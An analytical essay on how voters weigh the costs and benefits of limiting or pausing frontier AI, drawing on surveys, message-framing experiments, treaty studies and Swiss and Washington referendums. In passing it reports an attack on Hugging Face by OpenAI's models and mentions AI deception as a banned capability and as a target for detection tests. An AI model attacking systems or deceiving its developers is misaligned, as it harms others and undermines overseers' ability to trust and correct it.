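Barnett proposes taking cheap steps now, such as requiring new AI chips to report their location and developers to disclose what their models can do. Voters would probably accept these steps easily, since they wouldn't stop any current project. But the steps only keep a later limit possible, and voters would still have to accept that limit at whatever it cost by then.

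### When people expect the danger

All of this assumes that voters see the benefit as distant, and many may not. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of adults in the Bryson Gillette survey expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

Other surveys suggest longer waits. Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. In April and May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed, four times out of five, at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among members of the public and 2030 among experts. The public's median is years later than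 the date by which half of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected superhuman AI, which would be far more capable.

Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Bryson Gillette's respondents had just read how quickly superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI, while the forecasting panel had to give a date for a precise test. The panel's date may well be too late. During the survey, the research group METR reported that one system could already handle tasks of just over three hours at that success rate, slightly more than the public had predicted for the end of the year.

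The expected date greatly affects how sure a person must be before a limit seems worthwhile. The next table uses the same cost of 100, benefit of 300 and discount rate of 3%. Its middle row uses 2050. In the same survey, that was the experts' median forecast for when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century.

| When the benefit arrives | Value today if certain | Confidence needed to accept the cost |
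|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 259 | 39% |
| In 24 years (2050) | 148 | 68% |
| In 40 years | 92 | Even certainty is not enough |

Someone who expects a catastrophe within five years and supports a pause is protecting herself and her children, so we can learn little from her answer about what she would give up for people born in the next century. The polls on pausing AI mix such respondents with others who expect the danger much later. Pollsters could separate the two groups by asking respondents when they expect a catastrophe and reporting support for each group.

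An experiment on climate change gives some reason to doubt that campaigners can gain support just by stressing an early date. In *Discounting or Ideology?*, Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro recruited 801 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person was told that the country had to act immediately, within one year or within ten years, or was given no deadline. The deadline had no overall effect on support for action, while political ideology had a large one. Conservatives were, if anything, more supportive when the deadline was further away. Opinion on AI divides less by party, so a deadline might affect support for AI limits differently.

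Predicting an early date for a catastrophe also makes a limit harder to keep in law. Suppose voters accept a pause in 2027 because they expect a catastrophe by 2031, and 2031 passes quietly. Some will decide that the danger was never real, even if the pause is the reason nothing happened. Keeping the pause would require voters to go on bearing its costs after the date they had worried about.

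## Which descriptions of the danger change people's minds?

News stories about AI wiping out humanity make readers slightly more likely to believe that it could. But when researchers ask people which harms would make them act, for instance by signing a petition, extinction ranks last, well behind job losses. No published experiment appears to have tested whether any description of the danger makes people more willing to accept costly limits on frontier AI.

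A message can make people more worried, more supportive of a policy, or more willing to act, and it may do only one of these. For example, someone who already supports safety tests may become much more frightened without supporting them more strongly or writing to a senator.

### Extinction and loss of control

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test of extinction messages, three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about present harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in style.

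In the first experiment, the extinction items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, the rise was 0.25. Both rises are small, at about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause harms such as misinformation and job losses than to cause a catastrophe.

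Hoes and Gilardi define the extinction story as one in which AI escapes human control and disaster follows, so their results don't distinguish fear of dying from fear of losing control. The closest thing to a test of loss of control alone is a set of focus groups that Engagious, an American research firm, ran in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script about AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each passage.

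The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the persuasive effect as "sizable", but gives neither a figure for it nor the number of participants. The firm also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For example, it dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The account of the attack probably made catastrophe more believable, but these groups can't show by how much.

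The July groups had already supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" None of the six policies would stop companies from training larger models, so the groups don't show whether a more frightening story would win support for a pause.

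### Jobs, children and the environment

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about harms closer to people's own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose which would do the most, and which the least, to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

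Researchers call this method *maximum difference scaling*. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people pick it as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst. If 40 people pick a message about jobs as best and 10 pick it as worst, it scores +30. People can't rate every message highly, as they can with agree-or-disagree questions.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and all three scored similarly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages were picked as best and worst about equally often.

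But a ranking cannot show whether any message works, because one of the 18 would come first and another last even if all of them, or none, would persuade people to sign a petition. The study had no control group, and respondents were predicting their own behaviour. The accompanying focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions for messages about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

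Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction persuade people poorly. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and pay less attention to things unconnected to their own lives. Research on other subjects supports all three explanations, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI. Internet searches fit the third explanation. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several years of prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news reports that a 16-year-old had died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

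Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed using eight groups and measuring both stated intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores are relative, not percentages of people. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

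Extinction was the weakest theme in both the British and American studies. Jobs ranked first in the American study but well below the environment in the British one. Jobs may have ranked first partly because the American study included no environmental messages.

In an online experiment, Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and his co-authors found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

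### Future generations

None of these experiments tested an appeal on behalf of people not yet born. The closest evidence comes from a study of human extinction in general, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019). It used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

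People thinking about the number of deaths will choose the first difference, because it covers 80% of humanity and the second only 20%. But those thinking about the future will choose the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
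|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The British experiment had 1,251 participants and the American one 855, divided among these three versions and two others. The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, which more people did after the reminder. With everyone in each group included, the reminder still roughly doubled the share, from 19% to 39% in Britain and from 16% to 33% in the United States.

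Part of that effect may come from the wording. Participants read a reminder that if everyone died, "there will be no future for humanity", which nearly gives them the answer. Changing this judgement also need not change anyone's view of a pause if the safety of people now alive already justifies its costs.

In a smaller survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, people who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a fairly strong correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match). This suggests a difficulty in combining messages, because a campaign that dwells on how AI is ruining work and childhood could make the future seem less worth protecting. The survey doesn't show that one belief causes the other, and no one has tested this with AI messages.

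### Can worry about chatbots lead to limits on frontier AI?

The table sets out what the studies found for each kind of message. A dash means that none of them reports a result.

| Message | Concern | Support for a policy | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Belief in catastrophe rose by about a quarter of a point out of five (Hoes and Gilardi) | – | Lowest of six themes in the US (Trippenbach and colleagues); lowest in Britain (Social Change Lab) |
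| Loss of control | A real incident made catastrophe more believable (Engagious) | Support already existed without this worry | – |
| Jobs and children | – | – | Top themes in the US; jobs lower in Britain |
| Environmental damage | – | Support for regulation rose (Brodeur) | Highest in Britain |
| Future generations | More people judged extinction uniquely bad (Schubert and colleagues) | – | – |

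Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start by talking about jobs and children, even if their main fear is catastrophe. They argue that politicians can ignore AI because voters currently rank it below most other problems. Messages about harms people recognise would, in their view, make voters care more about AI and demand new laws, which would also reduce the larger risks. After a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and accept legal liability. The same requirements could later apply to models that might help someone build a weapon.

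They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single lasting cause. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that people won over this way may want only a remedy for the original harm. Parents who are angry about chatbots, for example, may be satisfied with an age limit. Campaigns against facial recognition are a real example. They persuaded cities such as San Francisco to ban it, but an article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about protest movements, describes victories of this kind as "disparate and localized" and aimed at specific harms.

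The evidence for the second step, that such messages would create demand, is fairly good if the aim is to get people to act. The evidence for the third step is much weaker. Nobody has shown people a message about children or jobs and then measured whether they became more supportive of limiting frontier development. The laws that Trippenbach and colleagues expect to result are also all mandatory standards or disclosure requirements, not pauses.

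A campaign about children that won such standards could even set back supporters of a ban, because far fewer voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll chose a ban when standards were the alternative. But a regulator set up to test chatbots would have staff, legal powers and access to the companies, which would make a later limit easier to enforce.

Environmental messages have the same problem, because people who oppose a data centre over its water use may be satisfied if the owner moves or redesigns it.

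Those who prefer to talk about extinction have no better evidence on this point. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article's main text reports only how people rated the dangers and benefits. An experiment could settle much of the dispute by showing people either a message about children or one about loss of control, then asking everyone about two laws, an age limit for chatbots and a pause on frontier training. If the message about children raised support only for the age limit, the objection would be right.

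Some critics also say that campaigners distract people from present harms by talking about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In their second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the future importance of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the third experiment did not find this effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the criticism largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that readers may be able to worry about both while funders and regulators still neglect one of them. Legislatures have limited time, so they could neglect one even if no voter's views changed.

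### Counter-arguments, time and cost

Participants in most of these experiments heard only one side. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read about AI's benefits, but nobody read about both the benefits and the dangers. In a real campaign over a pause, voters would also hear from AI companies.

Engagious tested an opposing script, which promised longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims and rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But extravagant promises are easier to dismiss than a warning about a law's drawbacks. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. A script built around that worry would have been a harder test.

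It is also unclear how long the effects last. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Schubert and colleagues describe asking participants again later. A rise of a quarter of a point just after participants read five headlines may disappear within a week, but a pause would need support for years.

One experiment tested experience of AI rather than a message, and measured people's views weeks later. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 workers tasks from either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss". The experience made little difference to what the workers later thought about using AI in government decisions, although factual information about the technology could change their views considerably. This is weak evidence against Neil Chilson's prediction that people will stop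 fearing AI once they have used it, because working briefly for an algorithm is very different from relying on a helpful assistant every day.

None of these studies combined a message with a price participants would have to pay. The closest substitutes are experiments that made people choose between preventing extinction and other public goals. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, first asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked this goal against seven others, it came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

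The researchers then tried to raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, one group first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They then answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth. This comparison, meant to show how much worse extinction would be, lowered the median likelihood at which people would make preventing extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when the same people divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other goals, their answers barely differed from the control group's. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other goal) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), they averaged 0.64 and the control group averaged 0.54, a difference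 that could be due to chance.

In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their average on the same scale was −0.69, almost identical to the control group's −0.68. The lesson lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century to 5%, compared with 12% in the control group.

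Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The two control groups differed by 1.2 points, about twelve times the effect of the city comparison. One group put preventing extinction ahead of the other goals, and the second group did the reverse. The groups came from different samples surveyed two months apart, but they had also been asked different questions beforehand. Participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, whereas those in the second had begun by estimating how likely extinction was. Asking people to picture the disaster may have made preventing it a higher priority for them than asking them to estimate its likelihood did.

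## Which features of a limit make its cost easier to accept?

Campaigners can choose how to describe the danger, but legislators can change the terms of the limit itself, including who runs it, what it is officially for, whether it depends on other countries and when it ends. Experiments suggest that these terms can matter as much to voters as a large difference in cost. Most of this research is about roads, climate treaties and traffic, and only some of it applies to AI.

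### Who runs it

When a government raises a tax to repair bridges, taxpayers know what they will pay, but officials could spend the money on something else next year. Voters who trust the body in charge should therefore accept a higher cost for the same promised benefit.

*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) tested this idea in three experiments on representative samples of Americans. In one, participants read about a plan to repair decaying roads by adding a few cents per gallon to the gas tax. Only the body in charge of the repairs varied. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) reports that support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would run the programme than when Congress would. The difference came from how confident people were that each body would keep its promises.

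Conservatives reacted most strongly, and their support doubled when local governments replaced Congress. (These are relative increases. A rise from 15% to 30% is also a doubling, and it would leave most conservatives opposed.)

The other two experiments changed the rules for spending the money. People were more willing to pay for a range of programmes, from environmental protection to border control, if the taxes went into a trust fund, a separate account reserved for one purpose. Handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them.

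That result is a problem for limits on AI, because an independent expert agency is the obvious answer to distrust of politicians. In AP-NORC's September poll, Labow reports, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. The Sanders and Casar bill would put a new cabinet department in charge, and the president would choose its head, so control could pass back and forth between the two parties.

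But the Army Corps is also unelected, and people trusted it. They may have trusted it because they had heard of it, whereas "non-partisan officials" could be anyone. If so, a limit might win more support if it were run by an agency with a long record than by a new one that Congress promised would be independent. Nobody seems to have tested possible AI regulators this way. Local governments could not enforce a pause, because a company could train its model somewhere else.

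Trust funds are also hard to copy, since a pause raises little or no money. Unlike a carbon tax, it would not pay for household rebates either. The closest equivalent to a trust fund may be to write the conditions for ending the pause into the law, so that officials could not drop it early or extend it for unrelated reasons. Trust probably matters more for a pause than for roads, because drivers can see whether someone has fixed a bridge, but most people cannot check whether a pause has made AI safer.

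### What it is for and who writes it

Voters who can't judge a rule's details may judge it by its stated purpose and who wrote it. For example, a rule that AI companies write for themselves may look lenient even if it isn't.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

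- their purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

A proposal's purpose mattered most, and people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose one aimed at safety. They were 2.9 points more likely to choose international rules than national ones, and 2.9 points less likely to choose rules from technology firms than rules from governments. The table gives the effects by country, in percentage points.

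| Country | Safety, rather than innovation | Technology firms, rather than government | International, rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 | −1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | −10.5 | −4.0 |

Chance could explain the safety figures for India and China, the figures on technology firms for India and South Africa, and the American figure on international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth, and that people in the two leading AI powers have less reason to want international rules.

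The 12.5 points understate how strongly people preferred safety, because the two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. By a rough calculation, people chose the safety proposal 61% of the time when the purposes differed. But they also chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, which is a gap of nearly 12 points over the other one. Random ordering stops this habit from biasing the results, but it suggests that many people had weak preferences or weren't reading closely. (About four in ten failed a demanding attention check, and the effects were slightly larger among those who passed.)

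People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. The best combination, safety rules that governments develop internationally, had an estimated average rating of about 4.8, compared with 4.5 for the worst. These features therefore affected which of two proposals people preferred much more than how strongly they supported either.

None of the proposals named a cost or stopped anyone from developing AI. A pause would gain support from its safety purpose if the alternative were a law to promote innovation. But mandatory standards, which most voters prefer to a ban, are also meant to keep people safe, so that purpose would help both policies equally.

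Americans were only slightly less supportive of rules written by companies than of rules written by the government, which suggests that a law would gain only a slight advantage over voluntary promises from being written by the government. Americans may not trust either companies or the government to write the rules. Across the seven countries, people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for government rules, but they were no more likely to say that AI needs regulation. Among Americans, however, Bullock and colleagues found a link between trust in government and support for slowing AI. Distrust may matter little when people are asked about "regulation" in general, but more when the government would gain the power to stop something.

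### Whether rivals also stop

A country that cuts carbon emissions on its own pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, since the climate depends on everyone's emissions. Voters might also find it unfair to pay while other countries don't.

Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to choose between climate treaties. YouGov surveyed 8,500 people, who each compared four pairs of treaties, according to an earlier draft, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012). The treaties varied in the number of countries taking part, the monitoring, the penalties and the cost to households, which ranged from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP.

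*A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) reports that support was about 15 points higher when 80 countries took part instead of 20, and 10 points lower when the cost rose from 0.5% to 1% of GDP. The draft puts the two effects at about the same size. By either estimate, wider participation could offset the support lost by adding 0.5% of GDP to the cost.

Independent monitoring and a small penalty for missing targets also raised support. In three of the countries, better treaty terms turned majority opposition into majority support, but in the United States they raised support from 29% to 47%.

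The draft also gives some evidence of why participation mattered. Before the survey experiment, respondents played a game in which they could contribute to a common good. Those who were more willing to match others' contributions cared more about how many countries joined a treaty, and so did those who placed more value on cutting emissions. Respondents seem to have cared about participation for reasons of both fairness and effectiveness.

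Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) found a smaller effect in a later experiment, reported in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*. They asked 6,000 people in Britain, France and Germany about a carbon tax. About 53% approved if their country acted alone and 59% if other major economies did the same. But when the researchers told people the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging effects of climate change, other countries' participation made almost no difference to approval. The article also cites recent studies in which foreign participation did not meaningfully affect support.

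The same researchers also tested household costs, this time including Americans. Support for a package of climate policies was 6 points lower at $107 a month than at $53, and 17 points lower at $213. The amounts tested in the other countries were similar. People also disliked costs for other countries, but only about a third as much as costs for their own. Americans might feel differently about costs for a rival such as China.

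Whether other countries take part should affect public support more for an AI pause than for a carbon tax. A household pays roughly the same carbon tax whether or not other countries have one, so their participation mostly just increases the benefit. If a rival also pauses AI, the benefit grows too, but the country that paused first also gives up less because it no longer loses its lead.

In an invented example, a national pause costs the United States 100, with 40 from delayed products and lost investment and 60 from falling behind China. Removing all the danger would be worth 300, but stopping only American companies removes a third of it, so the benefit is also 100. If China stops too, all the danger is removed and the loss of 60 disappears. Even if international inspections add 10, the pause then costs 50 and brings a benefit of 300.

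| | United States pauses alone | Both countries pause |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed products and lost investment | 40 | 40 |
| Ground lost to China | 60 | 0 |
| International inspections | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost | 100 | 50 |
| Benefit | 100 | 300 |

This saving depends on China stopping too. A country that breaks a climate treaty adds somewhat to global warming, but one that secretly trains a dangerous model might gain a decisive lead or cause the catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent. In Roussel and colleagues' game, the two countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level, and a smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Monitoring was only one feature among several in the climate treaties, but voters may insist on it before they support a joint AI pause.

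The seven-country experiment found no clear American preference for international rules, but a voter who objects to foreign officials making rules for American companies could still want China to stop. Legislators might appeal to that voter by making an American pause conditional on China's, with each government inspecting the other's data centres. If China refused, however, there might be no pause at all.

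### Whether it ends

A pause with a fixed end date limits what voters can lose. It also lets them try the policy before committing to it, which may make them more willing to accept it if they have overestimated the cost.

Most Stockholm residents opposed the city's congestion charge before its trial, which ran from January to July 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, roughly $1 to $3, each time they entered or left the city centre on a weekday during charging hours. Traffic into and out of the charging zone fell by about a fifth, and queues became noticeably shorter. In a referendum that September, about 53% of the city's valid votes favoured keeping the charge. A new national government made it permanent in 2007, and support continued to grow.

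Support was weaker in the surrounding area, where several municipalities held their own votes and most voters rejected the charge. Many of them presumably paid it to drive into Stockholm but did not live on the streets that had become quieter.

The comparison with AI is weak because Stockholm's drivers saw the benefit within weeks, and could see it again when the trial ended and much of the traffic returned. A two-year pause on frontier AI would provide no such evidence. Two years without a disaster would look the same whether the pause had worked or there had never been any danger, so voters would have no reason to change their minds about which was true.

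Voters could still learn something about the drawbacks of a pause from a trial. Opponents might predict a stock-market crash, mass layoffs and a Chinese breakthrough, and if none of these happened, some people would fear a longer pause less. But if some of them did happen, the losses would be much easier to see than the benefit. A government could try to make the benefit more visible by setting goals in advance, such as developing a test that reliably detects when a model is deceiving its developers. Progress towards that goal would show that the pause was achieving something, though not that it had prevented a disaster.

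An end date also makes a pause easier to undo. Once the pause expired, companies could resume training unless legislators voted to renew it, and those companies would have had two years to prepare their case against renewal. Ending the pause only when a safety condition is met avoids that vote, but then nobody can tell voters how long the pause will last. The Bryson Gillette survey offered people a safety condition or a permanent ban, but no fixed date, so it doesn't show whether they would prefer a date or a condition.

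### Leaving existing services alone

A pause that lets people keep using today's AI systems would require them to give up much less at first, but the benefit of keeping those systems would shrink over time relative to what they give up.

Suppose a woman values her AI assistant at $20 a month, and without a pause, improvements would raise that value by $5 a month each year. After one year, a law that withdrew the assistant would cost her $25 a month, while a pause that let her keep the old version would cost her $5. After four years, the figures would be $40 and $20. Letting her keep the old version saves her $20 a month in both cases, but that is four-fifths of the loss after one year and only half after four. The exemption therefore prevents a larger share of the loss when the pause is short.

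The effect on prices is harder to predict. Companies that could not train larger models might use their chips to run existing ones more cheaply. But some may be selling subscriptions at a loss because investors expect better models later, and a pause could end that subsidy.

The exemption would also let developers keep earning money from the models they already have. It would not help patients waiting for a treatment that needs a more capable model, or people whose jobs depend on building the next data centre, and it would not reduce the ground lost to China if China kept training.

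Deciding what counts as an existing service would be difficult. Developers retrain models to fix security problems or add recent information. A law that forbade retraining would gradually make today's services less useful, but one that allowed unlimited retraining would let companies turn an old model into a much more capable one without announcing a new product.

A compromise could allow updates that use no more than 1% of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that would be 10^24, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. But if training became three times more efficient each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, 10^24 operations would achieve as much after two years as 9 × 10^24 did at the start, which is almost the threshold. The allowance would therefore have to shrink along with the threshold, and users would get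 smaller updates.

An exemption also leaves any danger from existing models in place. Someone who supports a pause because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face may see little point in a law that lets OpenAI keep running them. If a regulator found one of the bill's banned "precursor" abilities, such as deception, in a model people already used, legislators would have to choose between withdrawing the model and weakening the ban.

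## What happened when voters elsewhere were asked to pay now for protection later?

In the spring of 2021, about 60% of Swiss voters backed a law to cut carbon emissions by making driving, heating and flying more expensive, but that June 51.6% of those who turned out voted against it. Apart from local votes on data centres, no electorate appears to have voted on a limit on AI, so the best evidence on whether support turns into acceptance comes from other fields. Five cases from Switzerland, Canada and Washington State cover climate change, pensions, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Because these cases were hand-picked, they can show which outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

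### Two Swiss climate laws

The CO2 Act, which Swiss voters rejected in 2021, would have raised a surcharge on car fuel and put a levy on flight tickets (Revill, 2021, Reuters). It would also have increased the carbon levy on fossil fuels from $106 to $231 per tonne, according to ZME Science. Drivers, households and air passengers would have begun paying soon after the law took effect. The benefit, a less damaged climate, would have come decades later and depended mostly on what larger countries did, because Switzerland produces about a thousandth of the world's emissions.

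Opponents of a new Swiss law can force a national vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures. Business groups and the right-wing Swiss People's Party forced a vote on the CO2 Act because they thought it was too expensive, and were joined by some young climate activists who thought it was too weak.

Two years later the government tried again with the Climate and Innovation Act, which set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050. Table.Media's *Switzerland saves climate law with subsidies* (2023) describes how the strategy changed from making pollution more expensive for consumers to paying people to switch. The new law contained no new taxes and offered 3.2 billion francs over ten years, partly to help homeowners replace old heating systems. That is roughly 36 francs a year for each resident, paid through the general budget and not shown on any bill.

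| Law | First poll | Second poll | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 Act (2021) | About 60% in favour | Still a majority | 48.4% |
| Climate and Innovation Act (2023) | 72% | 63% | 59.1% |

The 72% comes from Swissinfo's *Survey shows strong support for climate, tax and Covid laws*, and the result comes from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular vote on 18.06.2023* (2023). Swissinfo reports that 36% were against the law in the second poll and 1% were undecided, which leaves 63% in favour.

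Support for the two laws fell by almost the same amount, about 12 points in 2021 and 13 in 2023. Subsidies seem to have raised initial support for the second law without doing much to prevent the decline during the campaign. The higher initial support may instead reflect Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had made imported oil and gas look risky. Opponents argued that the second law would raise electricity prices, and more people believed them as the vote approached, though never a majority. The law also cost little, partly because it set a distant target and left most of the unpopular measures to later laws. It took effect in January 2025, so it is too early to say whether it will last.

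Proposals in Swiss referendums often lose support during the campaign. All five on the June 2021 ballot, including a Covid law and a terrorism law that passed, moved towards No during the main phase of the campaign, according to the *2nd SRG trend survey on federal referendum of 13 June 2021* (2021) by gfs.bern, a research institute that polls for the Swiss public broadcaster. At first, many people know only what a law is for. They then learn about its drawbacks during the campaign, and anyone still unsure can vote No to keep things as they are.

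As a rough guide, suppose support for a pause on frontier AI fell by 12 or 13 points in the same way. Support for the Sanders and Casar proposal would fall from 68% to about 55%, still enough to win. In Politico's poll, 48% of Americans wanted a pause and 31% wanted to continue, so 61% of those with an opinion favoured a pause. That share would fall to 48% or 49%, and the pause would lose. Two campaigns in one country are a weak basis for a forecast, but a proposal that starts near 60% could still lose.

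After the 2021 vote, gfs.bern surveyed 3,057 people with the right to vote. About 68% of those who had voted agreed that climate change would cause great damage and high costs unless the country acted more firmly. Even among No voters, 46% agreed. So a pollster could have found two-thirds support for the aim of a law that most people had just rejected. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2021* (2021) also reports how people answered the case against it:

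| Argument | Yes voters who agreed | No voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The law makes heating and driving dearer and weakens the middle class | 38% | 83% |
| Acting alone costs Switzerland a lot and helps the climate little | 28% | 75% |
| The country can't afford it after the pandemic | 18% | 54% |

Some of these people may have picked up the arguments after making up their minds. But when No voters gave their reasons in their own words, 53% mentioned the economy, most often saying the costs outweighed the benefits.

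When asked for their reasons, about 73% of yes voters mentioned the environment and 26% the next generation, but only 10% put the next generation first. Even those who mentioned it may not have meant people not yet born, since "the next generation" includes the voters' own children. Younger people, who would live longest with the results, were more likely to support the law, which won 62% of voters under 30 and 41% of those aged 70 or over.

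The drop in support may also reflect who voted. Two initiatives to restrict pesticides were on the same ballot, and they brought out farmers and other rural voters in large numbers. Keller (2021), in *The CO2 law is also rejected because of the strong mobilisation*, concludes that this turnout was probably responsible for the result. That is plausible, since the margin was only 3.2 points. Nearly 60% of voters took part in 2021, but only 42.5% did in 2023, when no farming initiative was on the ballot.

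### Washington State, before and after

Voters in Washington State, one of the more left-leaning American states, rejected a price on carbon twice. In 2016, about 41% voted for a tax that would have started at $15 a ton and risen to $25 the following year, with the money returned mainly through a cut in the state sales tax. In 2018, 43% voted for a fee that would have started at $15 a ton and risen by $2 a year, with the money going to environmental projects. Under either proposal, people would have started paying more for fuel and electricity within two years.

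Polls beforehand had overestimated support. In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) compared the results across precincts, the small districts in which Americans vote. They found that expected increases in energy costs explained part of the opposition, but ideology, measured by each precinct's votes on other initiatives, explained 90% of the differences between precincts. Conservatives preferred the version that returned the money and liberals preferred the one that spent it on the environment, so each design gained some voters and lost others.

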